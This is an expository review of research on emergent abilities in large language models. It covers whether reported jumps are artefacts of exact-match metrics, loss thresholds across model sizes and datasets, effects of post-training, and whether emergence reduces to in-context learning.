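Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections of openly available models with different training recipes, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. Scores did not jump at a particular model size on any of twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. This is strong evidence against a threshold common to all models, but weaker evidence against jumps within a model family, because if each family jumped at a different size, the average across all of them would still rise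 gradually.

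## Are the jumps produced by the choice of metric?

When an evaluator gives credit only for perfect answers, steady improvement can look sudden. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that scoring long answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", but they considered this an incomplete explanation at best. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the reported jumps come primarily from metrics that distort a smooth underlying improvement, and that tests with too few questions add to the effect.

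### From smooth loss to a steep score

The argument begins with the loss on the tokens of a correct answer. Because a token's loss is −ln p, a model whose average loss on those tokens is L gives each of them a probability of about

p = e^(−L)

If L falls smoothly as models get bigger, p rises smoothly towards 1. Schaeffer and colleagues used a power law for L as an illustration, though other smooth declines would also do. Now suppose that the answer is k tokens long and the evaluator uses exact match. If the model's chance of getting one token right does not depend on the others, then

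accuracy ≈ p^k

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 0.08% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 36% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

A rise in p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the score on 20-token answers, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 70 points. On a graph, the score would stay flat and then climb steeply, even though the model had been improving all along.

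The last column is the average number of wrong tokens, k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. It approximates the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the argument is right, jumps should disappear under this measure.

On multiple-choice questions the model only has to pick an option, so answer length can't explain a jump. The steepness comes from a threshold, which is a probability of 0.5 when there are two options. Suppose four models of increasing size give the right option probabilities of 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. The first two get the question wrong and the last two get it right. The Brier score, which for two options can be written as the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16.

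That explains a jump on one question, but the average score on a whole test will jump only if many questions cross the halfway mark at about the same model size. Otherwise it will rise gradually. This is one reason to look at easy and hard questions separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump still appears when the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions are changed.

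### Scores that round to zero

A test of 100 questions cannot record a score between 0 and 1%. A model with a per-token accuracy of p = 0.7 has a true accuracy of 0.08% on 20-token answers, so it will score zero on such a test about 92% of the time. The evaluator would need about 1,250 questions to expect a single correct answer, and about a million for a model with p = 0.5. With only 100 questions, the evaluator would usually record both models as unable to do the task.

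The problem is much milder with five-token answers. On a 100-question test, a model with p = 0.5 would get about three questions right, and would score zero only 4% of the time. But some tests are smaller. Wei and colleagues closely examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped, and one of them, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

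Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from their argument. Giving partial credit should turn the jump into a smooth curve. A larger test should show that small models score above zero even under exact match. As answers get longer, accuracy should fall geometrically, while the number of wrong tokens should grow roughly in proportion to length.

They tested these predictions on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy showed the usual flat stretch and jump when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, every model scored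 above chance under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length.

The result with more questions is the most convincing, because it keeps the original metric and still finds ability in models that had seemed to have none. The evidence for smoothness is weaker, because it comes from only four models, the largest of which was 26 times the size of the next largest. GPT-3's arithmetic had improved most within that gap, and four points can't rule out a sharp bend there.

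### The metrics in BIG-Bench

The team could not run most of the other models that had shown jumps, so it turned to published BIG-Bench results. Using the breakthroughness formula, it found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had labelled some abilities as emergent by hand. These appeared under four metrics, and exact match and ordinary multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of them.

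This would be weak evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, since most jumps of any kind would then appear under them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the benchmark often scores one task in several ways, and that the other metrics showed no jump. They could run a more direct test on LaMDA because its outputs were public. When they took tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

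"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, there could be 88,000 combinations of task, metric and model family, though the paper puts the number at about a million. Somebody searching that many curves will probably find a few that jump by chance.

### Jumps made to order in image models

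As far as the team knew, nobody had reported abilities that appear abruptly in networks that process images, so the team tried to produce some by changing the metric. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The team then scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off. For certain cut-offs, this score rose sharply at a particular network size.

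In another experiment, the accuracy of networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row without a mistake, the curve resembled a published jump on MMLU. They did the same with handwritten digits.

These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but they can't show that the jumps in language models arose this way, because a suitable metric can make almost any rising curve look steep.

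### Errors that depend on one another

The formula p^k assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote is false. This matters less than it might seem, because a model's chance of writing a perfect answer is always the product of its chances of getting each token right, given that all the earlier ones were right. The independence assumption is needed only to use the same p at every position and on every question.

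A mixture of easy and hard questions makes the curve gentler than the formula implies. Suppose that each answer has five tokens, and that a model has a 0.99 chance of getting each token right on half the questions and a 0.5 chance on the rest. The average chance is 0.745, from which the formula predicts an accuracy of 23%. The true accuracy is 49%, because the model gets nearly all the easy questions right.

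Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the formula on three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They used about 200,000 prompts for eight repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers and reversing lists, and found that p^k did not fit well. In their alternative, small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier tokens it needs, add up until they cross a threshold. The formula has two parameters. If one of them, the number of ways to go wrong, equals 2, it reduces to

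accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. Suppose that both formulas give an accuracy of 90% at length 10. Independent errors would then imply 81% at length 20 and 66% at length 40, while this formula gives 44% and 13%. The drop is steeper here than under independence, so dependence between errors need not smooth out a cliff. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues for the opposite correction. It holds that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text, so that accuracy falls more gently with length.

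Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. When they planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, though recent reasoning models did not. This dependence matters more for partial credit than for exact match, because a single error fails an exact-match test.

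### How much of the jump the metric can explain

A more serious problem is with the claim that the loss falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss over all text, but the argument depends on the loss on the answers to a particular task, which could behave quite differently.

The formula allows a rough check. Exact match is e^(−kL), so for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss on the answer has to fall about 22-fold, whatever the answer's length. Suppose the loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size, as the reducible loss did in the invented example at the beginning. The rise from 10% to 90% would then take a model about 29,000 times larger, so it would not look abrupt even on a logarithmic axis.

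GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with only a 13-fold increase in model size. By the same formula, its loss on the answers must have fallen about elevenfold, while the scaling law implies that its average loss fell by only about 17%. If the answer has three digits, the chance of getting each one right rose from about 43% to 93%. This calculation is approximate because it treats all sums as equally hard. But it suggests that exact-match scoring made the improvement look more sudden than it was, and that the model still improved at addition much faster than it did in general.

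Wei and colleagues had compared scores with loss in 2022, using the six LaMDA tasks. On all six, loss improved among models of up to about 27 billion parameters, while scores stayed near chance. This supports the view that models can improve while their scores stay flat. But on the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the loss curve also bent at the size where the score began to rise sharply, and the researchers could not use the curve to predict that size.

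On the three multiple-choice tasks, the improvement in loss was misleading because larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which lowered the average loss on wrong options as well as right ones. The two losses diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. Below that scale, a forecaster who tracked the loss on the right option would have seen steady gains from models that were no better at distinguishing right options from wrong ones. Schaeffer and others analysed this problem in a later paper.

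Wei and colleagues also found that jumps remained under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, three metrics that give partial credit for text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues show that two of the three can themselves change sharply. BLEU, for example, compares runs of one to four words and multiplies the results. A three-word answer has no run of four, so it can score zero even if it matches the correct answer exactly. In simulations, one version of ROUGE also changed sharply when the error rate changed only slightly.

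In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the critics, Wei points to scores that get worse over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Exact match can't produce this pattern from steady improvement, since p^k always rises when p does. He also plotted GPT-3's arithmetic performance against model size on a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

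*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps, since abrupt changes also occur in continuous metrics.

### Which score matters

Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei grants that 37 is closer to that than −2.591 is, but he sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author of the critique, takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The article gives the example of 100 + 278, for which 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34, yet exact match scores both as wrong.

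Token edit distance does not measure this kind of closeness either. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 1000, 9000 is one edit away and 999 is four, although a person checking a bill would prefer 999. The measure may still track a model's progress.

For many practical tasks, nobody has a good substitute for the strict score. One example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is the share of generated programs that pass their tests. The paper argues that people ultimately care about the nonlinear metric. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that can't do it at all.

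In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares emergent abilities to training for a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump increases steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. He accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under a softer metric, but denies that every emergent ability is a mirage. Reasoning usually requires a model to get a series of steps right, and one wrong step can make the later ones wrong too. In such cases the steep curve describes what the model can actually accomplish.

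The effect is large for long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, Sinha and colleagues calculate that it has an even chance of finishing a task of

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. At 99% accuracy per step that is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A test of single steps would record a gain of less than one percentage point. In their running-total experiment, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of being right throughout after 15 turns. The larger models lasted longer, a difference that the first turn alone would have missed. So strict scoring of long tasks can reveal progress that a finer score on short ones conceals.

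### Choosing a metric after the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric after other researchers had found the jumps. A critic discussing their paper on the forum LessWrong asked which metric anyone would have chosen without hindsight. The critic argued that people had picked accuracy for reasons unrelated to scaling, so the jump in accuracy was a surprise, and straightening the curve afterwards predicted nothing. In their own paper, Google DeepMind researchers also say they suspect "hindsight bias".

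The charge is only partly fair. The Brier score was proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, and BIG-Bench already included it. Another participant in the discussion argued that partial credit is a natural idea, and made the testable prediction that future progress on most benchmarks would have no sudden breaks if researchers kept using edit distance and the Brier score.

A smooth measure helps predict the score that matters only if we know how the two are related. For addition the relationship is fairly clear, because a sum is correct when all its digits are correct. Barak points out that nobody knows how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved them, so even an exact forecast of loss may not be enough to predict which new tasks the next model will manage.

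CSET gives a harder example, a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, some teams with a language model's help. It isn't obvious what to measure in a small model to predict when a larger one would make such plans significantly better. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls finding smooth measures "highly non-trivial" and says there is too little evidence that they exist for every ability researchers have called emergent.

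Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict exact match, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the critique does not explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

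### The paper and its reception

The paper is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It says that large language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. It also says that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. But Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming" in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the authors' university. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives went further, writing that the critique had "debunked" the 2022 paper.

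Neither claim follows from the experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a score near zero is poor evidence that small models are making no progress, and that a steep rise under exact match does not alone imply an abrupt change inside the model. Their results do not change the practical difference between large and small models. The 2023 experiments rescored existing models, whereas a forecaster trying to predict a new ability would have to choose a measure beforehand, extrapolate it to a model that does not yet exist, and convert the result into the score that users care about.

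## Do abilities appear at a certain loss rather than a certain size?

The parameter thresholds of 2022 failed because small models trained on more or better text reached scores that had once required large models. Loss depends on the amount of training text as well as on size, so it might better predict when an ability will appear. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by training more than 30 models on one body of text and comparing their scores at equal loss.

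### Equal loss, equal scores

The models shared a tokenizer and a design, and their training text was four parts English to one part Chinese. The team trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. It saved a copy of each of these three about every 43 billion tokens and tested every copy. It also trained 28 other models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens.

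The team used 12 tests, covering six kinds of task in both English and Chinese: trivia, predicting what happens next in an everyday situation, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and maths word problems. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when the team plotted their scores against loss, but on most tasks they had separate curves when it plotted the scores against training compute.

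Scores on eight of the tests improved from the first saved copy onwards. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the maths test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three long-trained models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed gradually. The question format can't explain the difference, because the reading test RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, and scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that RACE is easier because the model only has to answer questions about a given article.

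A small test can miss slow progress, but MMLU has 14,042 questions, so random guessing would score within 0.7 points of 25% about 95% of the time. Any ability that went undetected while scores were flat must have been very slight.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the evidence for a shared curve. All 28 shorter runs ended near chance on the four hard tests, so the evidence for a threshold comes from three training runs. Scores and losses from two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, also fell on shared curves, apart from the early training of the largest LLaMA model. Neither family could confirm the threshold, because no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released copies of the models from partway through training. Three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent did show a similar turning point in the three long runs.

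### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If guessing counts as a score of zero, then

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f(L) rises as the loss L falls. To find the model size at which the ability appears, they substitute the power law for loss, L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. The model reaches the threshold when

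L∞ + (N₀/N)^α ≤ η

Subtracting L∞ from both sides gives (N₀/N)^α ≤ η − L∞, and solving for N gives

N ≥ N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This version of the law assumes a fixed number of training tokens, so L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with that much text. Training on more text lowers L∞. The table uses η = 2.2 and an invented α of 0.34.

| L∞ | Gap to the threshold | Size needed |
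|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 7.7 N₀ |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 15 N₀ |
| 1.9 | 0.3 | 35 N₀ |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 870 N₀ |

Raising L∞ from 1.7 to 1.8 nearly doubles the model size needed, and at 2.2 or above no model would be large enough. The same ability can therefore appear at very different model sizes, depending on how much text the developer trains on. This fits with LLaMA-13B scoring higher on MMLU than the much larger GPT-3, although the two models' data also differed in quality.

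Taken literally, the definition covers almost everything a model learns, since an untrained model has a very high loss and no abilities. The four hard tests stand out because models reach their threshold loss only after a lot of training. The formula also describes a bend in the curve, so the score doesn't have to jump when the loss falls below η.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could have found the threshold of 2.2 by extrapolating scores from models with higher losses. But once one model has crossed the threshold, a developer can estimate when others trained on the same text will cross it. By the 6ND formula, the long run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model used about an eighteenth of the compute of the 32-billion run. A developer could therefore find some thresholds by training a small model for a long time before training a large one, provided the small model can reach a low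 enough loss.

### Does the threshold survive a change of metric?

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous metric, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose, which suggests that strict scoring did not produce the flat stretch.

The Brier score is harder to interpret, because it improved before the threshold as well. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives the four options the same probabilities, p₁ to p₄. If each option is correct equally often, the model's average Brier score will be

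0.5 + p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²

A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5. One that gives every option 25% scores (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, the best possible score for a model that ignores the question. So an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 may mean only that the model has stopped being overconfident. In these experiments, the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had dropped below the threshold.

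Du and colleagues think this also explains the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for Google's LaMDA models. They suspect that Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of options, because one of the published values would otherwise be implausibly low. If so, uniform guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. If they are right about the calculation, the objection is a good one, because most of the smooth improvement would have come from models that were still guessing.

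However, they scored GSM8K by exact match and did not try a continuous metric, so strict scoring could still explain some of the flat stretch there.

### Comparing losses between models

The figure of 2.2 applies only to one tokenizer and one body of text. Suppose two models give the same probability to a 1,000-byte passage, so each has a total loss of 550. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200, their average losses per token are 2.2 and 2.75. Researchers can remove this difference by measuring bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the number of bytes and by ln 2. Both models then score 0.79.

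That does not help when the texts differ. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) report results for a 417-million-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Its loss was 2.90 on pages of that kind and 3.89 on the Pile, a more varied collection. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on one public text and adjusting for vocabulary, though the result would depend partly on which text the evaluators chose.

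### Equal loss with different abilities

Models with equal loss on the same text can still differ in ability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to that minimum. They then tested how useful each model's internal representations were for other tasks by training a simple classifier on them. At nearly equal loss, increasing model size improved accuracy by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three kinds of text.

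They also trained a model with an extra objective designed to make its representations less useful. Its loss was 3.206, almost the same as the 3.204 of a normal model of the same size, but its accuracy on one task was 83.1%, compared with 89.9% for the normal model. A hypothetical model that just looked up the correct probabilities would have the lowest possible loss, but its accuracy on the task would be only 71.2%.

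Du and colleagues reply that real language models are far from their minimum loss, and that these tests involved further training while their own tests used only prompts. That is a fair response to the examples of the sabotaged model and the lookup table, which nobody would build for practical use. But Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with similar loss, so the problem also occurs without further training.

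Liu and colleagues proposed that how little a model's loss changes after a slight change to its parameters is a better guide than the loss itself. But Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on text descriptions of molecules and found that neither measure reliably predicted how well the models could learn chemical properties. As one model's pretraining continued, its loss kept falling while its representations became less useful on 26 of 36 tasks.

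*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge to the idea that language models gain abilities at a certain loss. The team trained mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts, on the same 125 billion tokens and tested them with ordinary prompts. Adding experts while keeping the number used per token fixed steadily lowered the pretraining loss, and scores on trivia and everyday common sense improved. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the models' loss on the correct answers fell at first but then rose while pretraining loss kept falling. Among models with equal pretraining loss, those that used more experts per token were better at maths.

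*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that in mixture-of-experts models, errors on language understanding and world knowledge closely followed pretraining loss, whatever share of the network was active. The two results are compatible and suggest that loss predicts such a model's knowledge better than its reasoning ability. Du and colleagues found a threshold on GSM8K, among other tests, but did not test mixture-of-experts models, which Nakamura and colleagues describe as standard in leading systems.

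### Why the training text matters most

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to find out what changes the relation between pretraining loss and task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers to a task. For models trained on one dataset, a formula much like the scaling law for loss fitted well:

task loss ≈ K (L − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

Here Eₓ is the lowest loss that models trained on this data could reach on ordinary text, E_y is the lowest they could reach on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve a great deal. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it slightly, and changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings barely moved it.

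The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. Llama is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and Mamba has a very different design. C4 is a collection of general web pages. The third column averages over five collections of ordinary text, and the fourth averages over five tasks.

| Model | Training text | Loss on ordinary text | Task loss | Loss on MMLU answers |
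|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on ordinary text, but their losses on MMLU answers are 2.24 and 5.33. So a loss threshold found with one dataset doesn't necessarily apply to another.

The rule that only data matters much has possible exceptions. One group of public models did not fit the expected curve, perhaps because they used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite a method that increases a network's depth during training and changes how loss translates into accuracy. Because they measured task loss, their results don't show when accuracy will rise above chance. On one science exam, the formula fitted well even though the Mamba models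 never did better than guessing.

Lourie and colleagues generalise the finding as "perplexity–capability correspondence", the principle that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity will have the same capabilities, whatever their size or design. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so a loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of about 9. The curve linking perplexity to capability differs from task to task, and it may be irregular or even change direction. A developer who accepts the principle can compare two designs by how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, without predicting any particular ability.

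They checked it on six multiple-choice tests with models of at most 268 million parameters, some with randomly chosen designs, and the results fell along common, though noisy, curves. This is weak evidence about difficult abilities, which models that small probably lack. The mixture-of-experts results count against the principle in its general form, because those models had the same training data and equal loss but performed differently at maths. Lourie and colleagues themselves say that changing the data breaks the correspondence, so the principle can't help a developer choose between datasets.

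### What post-training does to the relation

Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K, so a base model's loss threshold may not apply after the model is tuned.

Post-training can even reverse the ranking of two models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied copies of OLMo-1B, an openly documented model with a billion parameters. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to longer pretraining making a model more fragile, so that changes of the same size to its parameters destroy more of what it has learned. They reproduced the effect in much smaller models under controlled conditions, but did not find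 it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The type of post-training matters too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting from the same base models. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six tests of other abilities by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Base models that solved more problems when allowed several attempts generally did better after reinforcement learning.

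Pretraining loss can still predict performance after reinforcement learning if the amount of that training is held constant. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested this with language models trained on records of human chess games and then rewarded for solving chess puzzles. With reinforcement-learning compute fixed, pretraining loss was a good predictor of how many puzzles a model would solve at the first attempt. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Similarly, when copies of a billion-parameter model were pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, those with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement-learning compute. However, Nakamura and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not remove the differences in mathematical ability between their mixture-of-experts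 models, so a gap that pretraining loss fails to reveal can persist in the finished model.

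## Are emergent abilities just in-context learning and instruction following?

When researchers reported emergent abilities in 2022, they had usually put solved examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested models without either kind of help and found that very little of these abilities remained. They concluded that the reported abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, and that fears of larger models developing unforeseen dangerous abilities are misplaced.

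In-context learning can look a lot like reasoning. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives the example prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A base Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters answers 12, which follows the hidden rule of adding 1 to every sum.

### Taking away the examples and the tuning

Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters, from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. They used 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier work had called emergent. They tested base models and instruction-tuned models, with and without solved examples in the prompt, and compared the scores with random guessing. Their scoring accepted correct answers worded differently from the reference answer.

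Instruction-tuned models given examples showed the usual emergent pattern. But when base models were given no examples, only two of the 14 tasks still looked emergent. One was Hindu Knowledge, which asks about Hindu mythology and which a model can answer from memory. The other was Nonsense Word Grammar, which asks about the grammatical role of made-up words. Lu and colleagues counted this as formal knowledge of language rather than the ability to reason with it. On the other 12 tasks, the models did little better than guessing.

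Instruction-tuned models could do a range of the tasks without examples. In one logic puzzle, the model is given a few facts about the order of five books on a shelf and has to work out which is leftmost. A base model needs solved puzzles in the prompt, while a tuned model needs only the question. However, the tasks that tuned models solved without examples were largely the ones that base models solved with examples. Lu and colleagues took this overlap as a sign that both kinds of model were using the same mechanism.

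Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An ability is truly emergent only if the model has it without training on the task and without a demonstration in the prompt.
2. Base models without examples fail at everything except tasks that need only memory or knowledge of language.
3. Base models with examples succeed at many more tasks, so in-context learning accounts for the difference.
4. Instruction tuning teaches a model to use in-context learning when the prompt contains only an instruction.
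5. In-context learning gets stronger with scale, but it only does what the user's prompt specifies.
6. Larger models are therefore unlikely to acquire hidden abilities to reason or plan.

### Does an ability that needs a prompt count?

The argument starts from a stricter definition of emergence than the one it challenges. Wei and colleagues included tasks with examples in the prompt. If a small model fails with five solved examples and a large one succeeds with the same five, the ability is emergent by their definition, and the examples can't explain the difference because both models had them.

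A base model that fails without examples may also just not have recognised the request, since a question on its own is often a poor cue for an answer. In three-digit addition, a few solved sums in the prompt can show the model that the user wants sums, but they can hardly teach it to add, because they cover almost none of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. If the model then gets most new sums right, it must have learned nearly all of the method in pretraining.

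Bonial and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, largely accept this. In their account, the examples direct the model to relevant patterns it learned in training, and the model extrapolates from them, a process they call "context-directed extrapolation". If they are right, in-context learning explains how a user calls on an ability, but the ability itself is mostly explained by pretraining.

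Havlík objects to Lu and colleagues on more philosophical grounds. A network does nothing without inputs, and nothing at the level of individual neurons marks some inputs as examples and others as the question. Havlík concludes that whatever the network does with a prompt is a product of the whole model. This argument seems too broad, since it would also count a model that copied an answer from its prompt as able to solve the problem. Giving different models the same prompt is a better test, because it separates what the prompt supplies from what the model adds.

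The dispute is partly about words. Lu and colleagues have good evidence that the base models they tested could rarely do these tasks unaided, but that evidence doesn't show that the abilities were absent or that they didn't depend on scale.

### Is instruction tuning in-context learning without the examples?

Three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), looked for further evidence in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the 7-billion version of Mistral. They used 37 datasets rewritten as instructions and compared the tuned models with the base models on a range of tasks, some of which had been left out of the tuning.

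They also trained models to write their own solved examples before answering, and gave those examples to a base model. This tested the idea that a tuned model supplies its own context. The examples helped even on some tasks outside the tuning data, so the tuned model had learned something general about what an instruction requires.

For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the scores of the base and tuned versions were significantly correlated, and the other models showed a similar relation. Both versions did badly on prompts translated into Scottish Gaelic. Both also got worse when the researchers replaced informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2".

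A correlation is weak evidence of a shared limit, though. Suppose a base model scores 20%, 35% and 50% on three tasks, and its tuned version scores 40%, 70% and 95%. Bigoulaeva and colleagues used a measure that compares only rankings, so the correlation would be perfect even though the tuned model scores about twice as high on each task. Two different models could also produce a high correlation because some tasks are easier than others.

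Their more direct finding is that the tuned models could not solve any task that the base models failed when given examples. This finding rests partly on six BIG-Bench tasks, three of which had earlier been called emergent. Scores on these tasks were the most similar across all the setups, including the base model without examples, which generally scores close to chance. The similarity could therefore mean that all the models did poorly.

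Instruction tuning also seems to change in-context learning itself. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Berti and colleagues describe, gave models examples with meaningless labels, or with the usual labels swapped so that a favourable film review was marked "negative". Instruction tuning made models better at learning the meaningless labels but less likely to override the normal meaning of the swapped ones. If tuning only removed the need for examples, it should not have had these opposite effects.

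### In-context learning also depends on scale

Even if in-context learning explains the 2022 results, it doesn't explain why larger models are better at it. In the same experiments, small models kept to the ordinary meaning of the swapped labels, while larger ones could follow the examples if given enough of them. Only the largest models beat chance on a more abstract task, which required inferring a rule and using it to sort long lists of numbers into two classes. By the 2022 definition, that use of in-context learning is itself an emergent ability.

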